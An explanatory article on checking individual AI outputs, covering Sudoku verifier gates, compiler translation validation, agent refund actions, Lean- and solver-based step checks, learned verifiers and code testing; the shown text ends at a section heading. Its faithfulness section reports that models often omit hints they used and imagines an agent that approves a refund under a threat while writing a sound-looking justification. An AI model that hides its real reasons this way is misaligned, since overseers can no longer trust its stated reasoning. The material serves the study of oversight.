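# Checking Individual AI Outputs: Verification Before, During and After Execution, with Resampling and Repair

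## What does it mean to check one output instead of the whole model?

Case-level verification means checking whether one output of an AI system meets a stated requirement. The output might be a chain of reasoning, a computer program, or an action that an AI agent (a language model that can run commands and use outside services) is about to take. The verifier, which accepts or rejects the output, can be a set of software tests, a program that checks mathematical proofs, another trained model, or a person. When an output fails, the system can withhold it, generate a new one, or try to repair it.

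Model-level verification checks how the trained model behaves on all the inputs it could receive. *On AI Verification in Open RAN* (2025), a paper about AI in mobile networks, lists typical criteria, such as resilience to adversarial inputs and tolerance of missing features. The traditional tools are mixed-integer linear programming and logic-based solvers. They treat the model as a large system of constraints and search for an input that violates a criterion, but they scale poorly.

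Exhaustive checking works if the input space is small enough. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a method for neural networks whose inputs come from a finite grid. It runs the network on every allowed input, compares each answer with a formal ground truth, and corrects the errors that remain. Nobody can do this with a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments such a model reads), there are about $10^{470}$ possible prompts of just 100 tokens, and for most of them no one has written down what a correct reply would be. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes both problems, scale and missing specifications, as severe for large models. For vehicles, drones and robots, it recommends treating the model as an assistant and checking its outputs independently wherever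 someone can formally define "correct".

In practice, developers mostly settle for measuring a model's average performance on a test set, which can be misleading about a particular case. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a study of AI tools for regulated firms, reports an open-weights model that scored 92.7% across a whole battery of office workflows but 31.9% on one of them, account reconciliation. The model did about as well as chance at judging whether a statement balanced, and it got the size of the discrepancy right far less often. Even a uniformly high score doesn't show whether a particular answer is correct, a problem that Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, call the aggregate-instance gap. If a model has 99.9% expected accuracy, its user still can't tell whether a given answer is the one in a thousand that is wrong.

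### A gate for Sudoku

Kong and colleagues make their case using Sudoku, where checking an output is very easy. The puzzle supplies some digits in a nine-by-nine grid, and the player must fill in the rest so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. Those rules are the specification, an explicit statement of what an output must satisfy. A program can check a completed grid by looking for repeats in the 27 rows, columns and boxes and confirming that the original digits are still in place. Without the second test, it would accept a correct solution to a different puzzle. For a grid of side $n$, the work of checking grows as $n^2$, while finding a solution may take a search that grows exponentially.

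Neural networks can learn to solve these puzzles, but not reliably. SATNet solves 98.3% of puzzles that resemble its training data, with 31 to 42 digits given, but only 3.2% of harder puzzles with 17 to 34 digits given. AKOrN, the strongest purely neural solver in the comparison, solves 89.5% of the harder puzzles, but it has to generate 4,096 candidates for each one and vote among them. The remaining 10.5% of its answers break the rules, and the network's confidence does not reliably identify them.

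Kong and colleagues propose checking each of the network's answers with a verifier. If the answer passes, the system releases it. Otherwise, the system discards it and calls a sound symbolic solver, a conventional search program that returns a grid only when the grid satisfies every rule. At AKOrN's accuracy, 89.5% of answers pass the check, 10.5% of queries go to the solver, and every released answer is valid. The check takes less than a microsecond, while the network takes roughly 10 milliseconds to produce an answer. A less accurate network would send more queries to the solver, about 97% for SATNet on the same puzzles, but every released answer would still be valid.

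The guarantee is more impressive than the saving, at least for Sudoku. The same paper cites a conventional solver, Tdoku, that takes about 2.7 microseconds on a typical puzzle and 42 on the hardest ones, so anyone who already has the puzzle as digits has little reason to use the network. The gate is more useful where the fallback is slow, as in hard scheduling or routing problems, or where the input is a photograph or a paragraph of text that a conventional solver can't read. But with a photograph, the guarantee covers only the digits as the network read them, so a single misread digit can produce a valid solution to the wrong puzzle.

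The check takes little work here because it covers one grid, whereas a proof about the network would have to cover every possible puzzle, and because recognizing a right answer is easier than finding one. The verifier also doesn't depend on how the network works, so it remains usable when someone replaces the network. These advantages don't automatically carry over to other tasks. Kong and colleagues restrict their argument to problems where someone can write down hard constraints, verification takes little work, and violations do serious harm. Many requests to language models fail the first condition. Many tasks also lack a sound fallback, so the gate can only refuse, hand the case to a person, or have the model try again. Checking becomes expensive again if a person does it, so *The Checking Problem* treats the share of output that a human must still inspect as the figure that matters commercially.

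### The same bargain in ordinary software

In the late 1980s, Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed program result checking, which checks a program's answer on a given input without proving the program correct. Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, reproduce Blum's definition. A checker receives a program, an input and a confidence parameter $k$. If the program is correct on all inputs, the checker must output "correct" with probability at least $1 - 2^{-k}$. If the program's answer on this input is wrong, the checker must output "buggy" with at least that probability. If the program is right on this input but wrong on another, the checker may output either verdict. Kompella and Adleman also require the checker to run much faster than any program that solves the problem, since otherwise recomputing the answer would count as a check.

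Their example is modular exponentiation, the operation $a^b \bmod m$ on which RSA encryption relies. The checker picks a random number $r$, runs the program to compute $a^r$ and $a^{b+r}$, and tests whether $a^b \cdot a^r = a^{b+r} \pmod m$. If the program's value for $a^b$ is wrong, the equation fails unless the program also errs on one of the random exponents. So the checker first gathers evidence that the program is right on most exponents, then applies this test to the answer in question.

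Researchers next applied this approach to compilers, which turn source code into machine-executable code. Proving a compiler correct for every program it might translate is an enormous job, and every revision of the compiler means redoing the proof. *Translation Validation* (Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman, 1998) proposed checking after each run that the compiled code behaves like its source. If the check succeeds, an analyzer writes out a proof, which a very simple proof checker confirms. If it fails, the analyzer produces a counterexample, a concrete scenario in which the source and translation behave differently. *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler* (Necula, 2000) applied the idea to the GNU C compiler, comparing the program before and after each compiler pass without help from the optimizer.

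Namjoshi and Zuck's *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* compares the effort of proving a program correct with the effort of making its individual runs checkable. A proof of one 1,000-line compiler transformation took about 10,000 lines of proof script and more than a person-year of expert work. In another project, developers modified the same kind of transformation so that each run produced a certificate, a small piece of evidence that a simple program could validate. That took 200 extra lines and three person-weeks. The proof holds for every future run, though, while certificates add work to each run, and when one is invalid the user knows something is wrong but has no usable output.

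*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) describes a way to shift the hard part of checking a program from the receiver to the supplier. A computer that receives code from an untrusted source publishes a safety policy, and the supplier must attach a proof that the code obeys it. The receiver validates the proof with a short algorithm and can then run the code any number of times without further checks. If somebody tampers with the code or the proof, validation usually fails, and if it still succeeds, the altered code is also safe. The one output being checked here is a program, and the proof covers every run of it, but the receiver learns nothing about how reliable the program's author is. The same can be true when the author is a language model.

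Output checking was applied to AI as early as 2001. In *Mechanical a-posteriori Verification of Results*, Bartsch and Goerigk filtered the results of a safety-critical expert system through a correctness test, and used a theorem prover to show that any result passing the test was correct. They did not verify the expert system itself, which was complex and full of heuristics.

### Before, during and after a refund

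An agent works in steps, some of which have effects, whereas a Sudoku answer arrives all at once and does nothing until someone uses it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, treats an agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions and sorts verification methods by whether they run before, during or after execution.

Suppose an online shop's customer-service agent receives a request to refund a $120 pair of headphones. Under the shop's rules, the agent must confirm the customer's identity before opening an order, may refund only within 30 days of delivery, and needs a manager's approval to refund more than $100.

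Before anything runs, a verifier has the customer's message, the rules, and the agent's plan, which may be a list of steps or a short program. It can find that the plan opens the order before confirming identity, or that the approval step is missing. Rejecting the plan at this point prevents all of the harm. But no one has looked up the delivery date yet, so for the 30-day rule the verifier can only require that the plan include a step that tests it. Structural checks like these can be very dependable within their limits. *Composing Verifiable Conceptual Models via Building Blocks* (2026) describes a rule-based verifier for agent workflows that found every violation its developers had planted in a set of 48 test workflows, and did equally well on 168 variants with the same logic drawn differently. That result shows that the program implements its rules, but not that those are the rules a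 shop needs.

The verifier can next step in when the agent proposes a tool call, a structured request such as "refund order 4417, $120". It can see the exact arguments and the results of all earlier calls, including the delivery date, so it can settle the 30-day question. If it blocks the call, no money moves. But it can't take back an email in which the agent has already promised the refund, and it can't see what the agent will do next. Suppose the agent refunds $60, then another $60 a minute later. Each call is under the $100 limit, so the verifier will pass both unless it keeps a running total.

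Checking after the run offers the most evidence. An auditor can read the log of calls, results and messages, see both $60 refunds, compare them with the payment company's records, and find out whether the money arrived. By then, though, the refund has gone through. The shop may be able to recover the money and can fix the agent before the next customer writes in, but if the agent showed one customer's address to another, an audit can't undo that. The auditor may also find no trace of an action that the system failed to record.

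A system can run checks before, during and after execution. *Forethought* (Bhat, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool-calling system in which every step carries a contract, a set of conditions on its output. Developers check the program's structure before deployment, an engine enforces the contracts as the program runs, and a trace records each result for later inspection. The system guarantees, among other things, that no call goes out until every parameter has a value. In the shop, that would stop a refund with a blank order number but not a refund on the wrong order, because matching a request to the right action depends on a small language model, whose accuracy the developers can measure but not prove. On four tool-calling benchmarks, the system improved accuracy by a median of 32% over prompting the same base model directly. Most of the gain disappeared when the researchers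 removed the contracts and control logic but kept the component models.

### What a pass proves

Passing a check always means meeting a particular specification. Namjoshi and Zuck define a specification as a relation between inputs and outputs, in effect the set of all acceptable pairs. A verifier is sound if it never accepts a pair outside that set. A verifier that rejects everything is sound, so a useful one must also accept most correct outputs.

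Even a sound verifier can enforce the wrong thing. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, distinguishes soundness from fidelity, the match between the formal specification and what people require. If a programmer at the shop encodes the 30-day rule with the order date instead of the delivery date, the verifier will correctly apply the encoded rule and turn away customers who are entitled to a refund. Tan also shows why a verifier sometimes needs an answer besides pass and fail. In a trial on designing an aircraft wing spar, an AI-written geometry program passed all 23 of its deterministic checks and went into the analysis at the first attempt. Some of the computed stresses looked favourable, but there was too little evidence that the calculation had converged. Under rules fixed in advance, the criteria for those stresses went to an engineer for judgement instead of counting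 as passed.

Most verifiers for language-model outputs are not sound. Tests miss bugs, and a model that judges another model makes mistakes of its own. Two rates describe such a verifier. The true acceptance rate, written $\tau$, is the share of correct outputs that it accepts. The false acceptance rate, $f$, is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. A user who has just seen an output pass wants to know something else, the precision of acceptance: the share of accepted outputs that are correct. If a fraction $p$ of all outputs are correct before checking, then

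$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,\tau}{p\,\tau + (1-p)\,f}$$

Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of wrong outputs ($f = 0.10$) and 95% of correct ones ($\tau = 0.95$). If 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, it accepts 10 wrong outputs and 855 correct ones, so 1.2% of the outputs it accepts are wrong. If 500 are wrong, it accepts 50 wrong and 475 correct, and the share of errors among accepted outputs rises to 9.5%. If 900 are wrong, it accepts 90 wrong and 95 correct, so nearly half of the accepted outputs are wrong.

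The verifier is the same in all three cases. A pass multiplies the odds that an output is correct by $\tau/f$, here 9.5, whatever the odds were before. Users therefore can't judge how far to trust an accepted output from the verifier's error rates alone. They also need to know how often the model is wrong on the kind of task at hand, and that figure can change sharply when the tasks get harder, as it did for SATNet. A sound verifier avoids this problem because its $f$ is zero, which makes the precision 100% for any model that ever gets an answer right.

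The same arithmetic applies to rejections, with the opposite effect. When 100 of the 1,000 outputs are wrong, the verifier rejects 90 of them along with 45 correct ones, so a third of its rejections are mistakes. For the shop, that could mean that one in three blocked refunds was owed to the customer.

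## How can a chain of reasoning be checked step by step?

Many language models write out their reasoning before giving an answer. In one benchmark problem, a shirt costs $14.40 after a 60% discount, and the model has to find the original price. The buyer pays 40% of the original price, so the answer is $14.40 / 0.4 = $36. With an answer key, a program can check a model's final answer by comparing two numbers.

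The reasoning may be wrong even when the answer is right. Suppose a model writes that the sale price is 60% of the original and that 14.40 / 0.6 = 36. It has misread the discount and then divided incorrectly, and the two mistakes cancel. Whether each step is valid is therefore a separate question from whether the answer is correct. A proof has no short answer to compare, so the validity of its steps is almost all there is to check. Even valid steps may not reflect how the model reached its answer. A model that had seen this problem in training could recall "$36" and write a flawless derivation around it.

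### Translating each step into Lean

Lean is a programming language for mathematics with a built-in proof checker, which accepts a proof only if every inference follows from the rules of logic. *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses Lean to check solutions written in ordinary language. It samples five solutions to a problem and has a language model split each one into steps. For each step, GPT-4o either decides that there is nothing to check, as when the step only restates the question, or writes a Lean theorem that, if true, supports the step. Another model, DeepSeek-Prover, then tries up to 16 times to prove the theorem, and Lean checks the attempts.

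In the shirt problem, the step to check is "So, the original price of the shirt was $36." With $s$ for the sale price and $p$ for the original price, the theorem is

$$s = 14.40 \;\text{ and }\; s = 0.4\,p \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; p = 36$$

The proof substitutes 14.40 for $s$ and uses a standard linear arithmetic routine for the rest. Lean accepts the proof, which confirms that the division is correct. But GPT-4o supplied the 0.4 when it turned "60% off" into a hypothesis, and Lean can't check that translation. If GPT-4o had written 0.6 instead, Lean would have accepted a similar proof that $p = 24$.

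Each step ends in one of four states: nothing to check, no usable Lean statement, proved, or not proved. The last is ambiguous, because the step or its translation may be wrong, or the prover may have run out of attempts. Safe therefore doesn't reject a solution over one unproved step. A small neural network turns the sequence of states into a score. The system combines this with a score from a process reward model, a model trained to rate reasoning steps, and submits the highest-scoring solution.

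When Liu and colleagues ran the procedure on solutions to 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, 30,809 of 43,652 steps (about 71%) became valid Lean statements. The prover proved 25,017 of these, or 57% of all steps. A language model acting as a judge rated 19% of the Lean statements as poor matches for the original steps. A proved step was only a modest sign that the whole solution had worked, since 56.7% of proved steps came from solutions with the right final answer, compared with 40.4% of unproved steps.

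The gain in accuracy from adding the Lean results was correspondingly small. A single attempt by Llama 3.1 8B solved 49.1% of the MATH-500 test set. Choosing among five attempts with the process reward model alone raised this to 58.1%, and adding the Lean results raised it to 60.0%. For GPT-4o, the three figures were 76.9%, 79.8% and 80.4%. Liu and colleagues estimate that checking a step this way takes 4 to 8 times as many model queries as scoring it with a process reward model.

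### Checking while the model is still reasoning

Safe examines a solution only after the model has finished it. *HERMES* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lets the model pause and request a check on any step it considers critical. A translator model writes the step as a Lean statement, which has to compile. A model then translates the statement back into ordinary language, and a language model judges whether this back-translation means the same as the original step. If it doesn't, the translator tries again, up to four attempts in total. If the translator had written 0.6 for the shirt, the back-translation would read "the sale price is 60% of the original price", and the mismatch with "60% off" should be easy to spot.

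The prover then tries to prove the statement and its negation in parallel. A proof of the negation shows that the translated step is wrong, which helps to separate false steps from those that are merely hard to prove. The reasoning model receives the result (proved, disproved or undecided) and continues accordingly. The system stores proved steps in a memory, from which it draws hypotheses for later translations.

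Back-translation protects against the translator's mistakes but not the reasoning model's. Suppose the model writes "the sale price is 60% of the original, so the original price was $24", and the premise contradicts the problem. A faithful translation still gives a true theorem, because the conclusion follows from the premise, so the step can pass.

Ospanov and colleagues had people audit translated steps from the model DeepSeek-V3.2. The translations were faithful 86% of the time on MATH-500 and 80% on the 2025 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. The prover found proofs for 87% of translated steps on MATH-500 and 76% on AIME. These figures cover only the steps the model submitted, about 5 per problem on MATH-500 and 10 on AIME, so they aren't comparable with Safe's share of all steps. Geometry caused the most failures. Lean's mathematical library contains about 5,800 declarations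 on geometry, compared with more than 56,000 on algebra.

With these checks, DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy rose from 95.8% to 98.4% on MATH-500 and from 50% to 70% on AIME. The AIME set has only 30 problems, so the larger gain is six problems. The case for formal checking is weaker for OpenAI's o3-mini. Its accuracy on AIME rose from 63.3% to 86.7%, but it already reached 83.3% when a reward model that rates whole solutions chose among five ordinary ones.

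HERMES has a clearer advantage in efficiency. The model writes about as much reasoning as in one ordinary attempt, while methods that generate five solutions and pick one write 4 to 6 times as much. Total computation, including the translator and prover, also stays close to that of a single attempt. With the small model Qwen3-8B, generating 20 or more solutions and choosing among them with a reward model was more accurate than HERMES, but used roughly 28 times as many tokens.

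Translation seems to be the bottleneck. On HARDMath2, a harder benchmark, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored between 15% and 17% when the translator had one attempt per step, whether the prover had one attempt or 16. When both had four attempts, it scored 30.3%.

Lean suits mathematics, but models also reason about tax rules and everyday facts. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks each step of that kind of reasoning before the model moves on to the next. It uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once. The model must write each step as the premises it uses, any background assumption (such as "a father is a parent"), and the conclusion. GPT-4o-mini translates these into constraints for the solver.

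The solver tests whether a conclusion follows by checking whether the premises and the negation of the conclusion can all be true together. If they can't, the conclusion follows. In one example about invented creatures, Alex is a zumpus, every zumpus is a yumpus, and no yumpus is cold. Adding "Alex is cold" produces a contradiction, so Alex isn't cold. A model instead tried to infer that Alex isn't cold from the fact that zumpuses are dull, which doesn't follow because Alex could be both dull and cold.

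Any conclusion would pass this test if the premises contradicted each other, because nothing could satisfy them all. LogicTrack therefore also checks that the premises are consistent, and a language model judges whether they come from the problem and whether the background assumptions are acceptable. The system combines the results into a score, and if the score is too low, the model rewrites the step using a description of the failure. After two failed rewrites, the system accepts the best-scoring version. A finished trace can therefore contain steps that failed, whereas the Sudoku gate never released an invalid grid.

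With LogicTrack, GPT-4o-mini's average answer accuracy over eight benchmarks rose from 70.7% to 78.5%, and the share of its steps that the solver could not verify fell from 37% to 19%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose only from 81.0% to 81.1%, and more than half of its steps remained unverified. On tax-law questions, its unverified share rose from 55% to 68%. Answer accuracy is the better measure here because LogicTrack selects steps using the same test that later counts them as verified. Computation grows with the length of the trace because every step needs a translation, a judgement and a solver run before the model can continue, and each rewrite repeats them.

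### When the formal statement has a different meaning

Safe, HERMES and LogicTrack all depend on autoformalization, the machine translation of ordinary language into a formal one. A translation can be grammatical and still wrong. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a textbook theorem: every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. For a function $f$ on a nonempty compact set $K$, a correct translation requires a single point $x$ at which $f$ is at least as large as everywhere else:

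$$\exists x \in K \;\; \forall y \in K : \; f(y) \le f(x)$$

Now swap the quantifiers:

$$\forall y \in K \;\; \exists x \in K : \; f(y) \le f(x)$$

This requires only that for every point $y$ there is some point where $f$ is at least as large, and $y$ itself is such a point. The statement is true of any function, so its proof is trivial and establishes nothing about maxima. Omitting the condition that $K$ is nonempty causes a different problem. It makes the translated statement false, because the empty set is compact but has no point at which a function could attain a maximum. A checker that relied on these translations would accept the first without a proof of the original theorem, and would fail to confirm the second although the original theorem is correct.

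*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens using 227 statements from university textbooks. The most successful system in the main comparison was a GPT-5.2 agent that could consult Lean's error messages. Lean compiled 87.2% of its translations, but only 57.7% of the 227 also satisfied two LLM judges that compared them with the originals. Human reviewers confirmed that 54 of the 67 translations that compiled but were rejected by the judges were wrong. Feedback from Lean helped the agent produce more statements that compiled, but nearly half of that gain came from statements that failed the comparison of meanings.

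Newer models do far better. When GPT-5.2 graded translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, it accepted 83% from each, compared with 21% of its own single-attempt translations. Zhang and colleagues then had other models review the 54 rejections, which classified only 4 as translation errors, so most of the remaining gap came from the judge.

Textbook theorems are almost all true, though, and a step checker also has to handle false steps. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates undergraduates' proofs into Lean and returns feedback in ordinary language. The translator is required to keep a student's mistakes, because silently repairing them would hide them from the student. A translator that repairs a model's reasoning would hide errors in the same way. Suppose a model writes 14.40 / 0.6 = 36 for the shirt and the translator changes the 0.6 to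 0.4. Lean will correctly accept the resulting true statement, and the model's false step will pass.

Some systems try to make the comparison of meanings more exact. *FaithSieve* (2026) describes a checker that separately scores features such as the objects involved, the direction of each implication and the order of the quantifiers. A translation passes only if its total score and every critical score exceed a threshold, but a language model still assigns the scores. *M2F* (2026), on translating whole textbooks and papers, leaves the final decision on each theorem statement to a human expert because reviewing models can fail in the same ways as the translator.

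That human review is much easier for a complete formal proof than for a series of separate steps. Guo and colleagues observe that recent high-profile AI results in mathematics often pair a model's search for a proof with formalization. Suppose a model proves the whole theorem about maxima in Lean. Lean checks every inference, so a gap anywhere makes the proof fail. However long the proof is, a mathematician needs to compare only the final statement and the definitions it uses with the intended theorem.

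When each step is formalized separately, each translation can be wrong. If each is faithful with probability 0.8, as in the AIME audit of HERMES, and the errors are independent, all ten translations in a ten-step solution will be faithful only about 11% of the time. Steps without a translation have no formal support. Even ten correctly translated and proved steps don't establish the answer unless their hypotheses come from the problem or from earlier steps. A complete formal proof avoids these weaknesses, but is possible only where someone has formalized the necessary background. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* that formal libraries are still far from covering modern research mathematics.

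### Checkers that learn from examples

A learned checker reads each step as written, without translating it, and returns a score or verdict. It can handle every step but can't guarantee that its judgments are correct. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) recounts that early learned verifiers scored complete solutions. Lightman and colleagues established the modern process reward model in 2023 with PRM800K, a dataset of roughly 800,000 labels on individual steps.

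Labelling steps by hand is expensive, so later projects such as Math-Shepherd labelled them automatically, based on whether a step tends to lead to the right final answer. The score therefore reflects how likely a step is to lead to the right answer, rather than whether the step is correct. In the faulty solution to the shirt problem, a model trained this way could rate "14.40 / 0.6 = 36" highly because the right answer comes next. This matters a great deal when deciding whether an argument is valid, but it may not matter much when choosing among finished solutions. In the Safe experiments, for example, Math-Shepherd's process reward model accounted for 9 of the 11 points that Llama 3.1 gained. Developers also use step scores to steer a model while it is still writing, which a later section covers.

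A generative verifier works differently. It is a language model that writes out an assessment of the solution before giving its verdict. Researchers compare both kinds of checker on ProcessBench, a benchmark in which the checker must either name the first wrong step or declare the solution correct. If $a$ is the share of correct solutions that it accepts and $b$ the share of flawed solutions in which it finds the first error, its score is

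$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

This harmonic mean is low if either share is low, so a checker can't do well by accepting everything.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, scored 78.3 out of 100 on ProcessBench. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM still had the best overall result in the comparison in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026). But ProcessBench mostly contains problems with short answers, many of them easy. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions that leading models of the time had written for 80 recent olympiad-level problems. Mathematical experts spent more than 500 hours grading all 1,860 steps, and marked a step as correct only if the solution also justified it sufficiently. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were right throughout, so a good average over steps can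 be a poor guide to whether whole proofs are correct.

On this harder benchmark, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B fell to 37.3. GPT-5, as a generative verifier, scored highest of the 29 checkers, at 69.7. The weaker checkers accepted almost everything. The scores for Llama 3.3 70B imply that it accepted about 98% of the fully correct solutions but found the first error in only about 1% of the flawed ones.

Specialized checkers also go out of date quickly. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* that the Qwen process reward models required 860,000 training examples, and that newer, much smaller general-purpose models already outperform them. Using a general model as the checker avoids this specialized training, but the model has to write an assessment of every solution.

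A verifier can write such assessments without actually checking the step. In one solution that Zhou and colleagues examined, a step simplified $(x - 16 + 100) - 25$ to $x + 44$ instead of $x + 59$, and the verifier, Qwen3-8B, repeated the error rather than redoing the sum. Zhou and colleagues suspected that the verdict was already fixed before the model wrote the corresponding paragraph. To test this, they compared the model's activations just before paragraphs that wrongly accepted a step with those just before paragraphs that correctly rejected one. Adding the difference to the activations made the verifier stricter, and a similar adjustment made it more lenient.

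Stricter checking caught more errors but also rejected more sound solutions, so the researchers developed a method that chooses the direction of the adjustment separately for each solution. On Hard2Verify, a version of Qwen3-8B adjusted this way scored 2.2 points higher than the same model polled repeatedly, using a seventh of the computation.

Stronger verifiers can be too strict by default. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a benchmark of advanced proofs, reports that GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, nearly always because it penalized them too harshly, and also missed many real errors. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) found that small open models were up to about 10% less accurate than leading ones, but up to about 25% less consistent when judging the same proof again. With better prompts, Qwen3.5-35B performed as well as Gemini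 3.1 Pro.

### Giving ordinary language a formal structure

Formal proofs are easy to check partly because they come in self-contained pieces with explicit premises. Barkallah and colleagues' method, pseudo-formalization, gives a proof that structure but leaves the mathematics in ordinary language. A language model rewrites the proof as modules, each with its premises, conclusion and the argument between them, and records which modules rely on which others. Modules may not rely on one another in a circle.

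The model then checks each module separately, assuming that the conclusions the module cites are correct. A further call separates serious objections from those about typos or harmless ambiguities, and maps the serious ones back to the original text. The system can repeat the whole procedure and reject a proof if any run finds an error.

The method works well when a proof relies on a stronger version of an earlier result than it actually proved. In one olympiad solution, the model had shown that a set $S$ could not contain both a number $d$ and its negative $-d$. Later it argued as though all nonzero members of $S$ had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. In a long proof the two passages may be pages apart, but the module for the later lemma lists the earlier result among its premises, so the checker receives both together. If the modules are short,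 each check stays short however long the proof is, which helps because language models tend to perform worse on long inputs.

Barkallah and colleagues compared pseudo-formalization with having the same model judge the original text. On Hard2Verify, using GPT-5.4 mini and eight runs, both approaches found around 90% of the wrong steps, but pseudo-formalization raised 28% fewer false alarms per proof. Both did much worse on 100 real research papers whose authors had later corrected an error. They missed roughly 40% of the known errors after eight runs, although pseudo-formalization missed fewer.

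They also tested GPT-5.5 on 16 research-level proofs in which expert referees had found 24 errors. One run of pseudo-formalization found 66% of the errors, compared with 54% for direct judging, a difference of about three errors. The share of false alarms was about the same for both methods.

In principle the method can handle any written proof, but rewriting a proof may change its meaning, as translating it into Lean may. An optional pass compares the two versions and fixes discrepancies. The cost of each run includes the rewrite, one call per module and the final weighing of objections. To save money on the research-level proofs, the researchers rewrote each proof once and reused the result.

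This kind of structure may not always be worth using. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) evaluated a system of open-weight models that rewrites a solution as typed steps and has LLM judges either certify the answer or decline to give one. On AIME problems, certified answers were correct 46 percentage points more often than unchecked ones, but the system answered only 21% of attempts. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, its strongest configuration gained 31 points and answered 35% of attempts.

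A much simpler method sampled several answers, using the same number of output tokens as the step checker, and kept those on which the samples agreed most. When it answered 35% of attempts, 82.9% of its answers were correct, compared with 87.6% for the step checker across configurations. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −8.2 to 18.5 points, so the experiment can't show which is better. Gupta and colleagues also found that 52 of 88 problems in a diagnostic sample ended because the system could not construct a valid set of typed steps, not because of a judge's verdict.

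### Does the text show how the model reached its answer?

A proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model found it. But people also read reasoning traces to learn why a model gave an answer or took an action, which works only if the trace reflects the process that produced the result. Researchers call this property faithfulness, and the evidence that reasoning traces are faithful is mixed.

Researchers can test whether a written chain of reasoning reflects how a model reached its answer by slipping a hint into the question and checking whether a model that uses the hint mentions it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models mentioned the hint in only 1% to 20% of cases. It also cites an evaluation of 12 open-weight models whose faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and training method predicted faithfulness better than model size did. Other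 researchers corrupt individual steps and measure the effect on the answer. In one such experiment, the effect vanished 70% to 85% of the way through the chain, which suggests that the answer was effectively fixed by then and the remaining steps did not influence it.

These tests measure different things, so their percentages can't be combined into a single rate of unfaithful reasoning. They show that a reader can't assume the written reasoning includes everything that influenced the answer. Training that penalizes certain content in the reasoning can make it even less informative.

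Step checkers examine only what the model wrote, so they don't solve this problem. If a model took its answer from a hint and then wrote a sound derivation, every step would pass. The shop's refund agent could approve a refund because the customer threatened to leave a bad review, yet justify it with a sound argument from the 30-day rule. The shop can check whether the rule allows the refund, but it can't tell from the argument whether the agent would have approved it without the threat.

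## How can generated code be checked before it runs?

A program behaves the same way whatever led the model to write it, so a verifier can judge the code even if the model's written reasoning is unfaithful. Checks differ greatly in what a pass establishes. Compiling takes seconds and shows very little, while a full proof covers every input the specification allows. Some checks do run the code, but in an isolated environment where it can't touch real data.

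The differences show up even in a small Java function that adds the whole numbers from 1 to $n$:

```java
int total(int n) {
    int result = 0;
    int i = 0;
    while (i < n) {
        i = i + 1;
        result = result + i;
    }
    return result;
}
```

The function looks right and works for small $n$, but it fails once the sum exceeds 2,147,483,647, the largest value that Java's ordinary 32-bit integers can hold. This first happens at $n = 65{,}536$, where the correct answer is 2,147,516,416 and the function returns −2,147,450,880.

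### Checks short of a proof

The compiler confirms that the code is valid Java and that its types fit together, so the rest of the program can't pass the function a name where it needs a number. But it would also accept a function that always returned 0.

A static analyzer examines the code without running it and looks for particular faults, such as a variable that the program reads before setting. An analyzer that tracks the possible range of each variable might warn that `result` could overflow, even in a program that never uses an $n$ above 100, where the overflow can't happen. A clean report means only that the analyzer found none of the faults it looks for.

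Example tests run the function on chosen inputs and compare the results with known answers. For example, a test can check that `total(4)` returns 10. This catches a common mistake, adding `i` before increasing it, which gives 6. A test of `total(0)` would miss the mistake because both versions return 0. Passing shows only that the function is right on the tested inputs, and few people would think to test 65,536.

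In property-based testing, a developer states a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool generates inputs that might break it. Some natural rules hold even when the code is wrong. In Java, `total(n)` = `total(n-1)` + `n` holds even at 65,536, because the addition on the right overflows in the same way as the one inside the function. The rule that `total(n)` is at least `n` fails there, but the tool has to try a number that large to find the failure. Language models can also propose the rules. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes an agent that infers rules from code and then tests them. The agent found bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, three popular Python packages. The researchers checked the findings extensively by hand, which is sensible because a failed test can also mean that the agent inferred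 the wrong rule.

The software consultancy Thoughtworks defines model checking as systematically exploring the possible states of a system. It can work on a design before any code exists, and Amazon Web Services has checked the replication mechanisms of its DynamoDB database this way. Bounded model checking of code stops after a fixed number of steps. For `total`, the tool might unroll the loop 100 times, translate the result into constraints, and have a solver look for an $n$ between 0 and 100 that gives a wrong answer. If the solver finds none, the check has covered all of those values but not larger ones such as 65,536.

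For this function, 101 ordinary tests would provide the same evidence. Bounded checking is more useful when the program takes few steps but has many possible inputs. A function that compares two 32-bit numbers has $2^{64}$ possible inputs, and a solver can rule out errors on all of them without trying each one.

### Proving the sum correct

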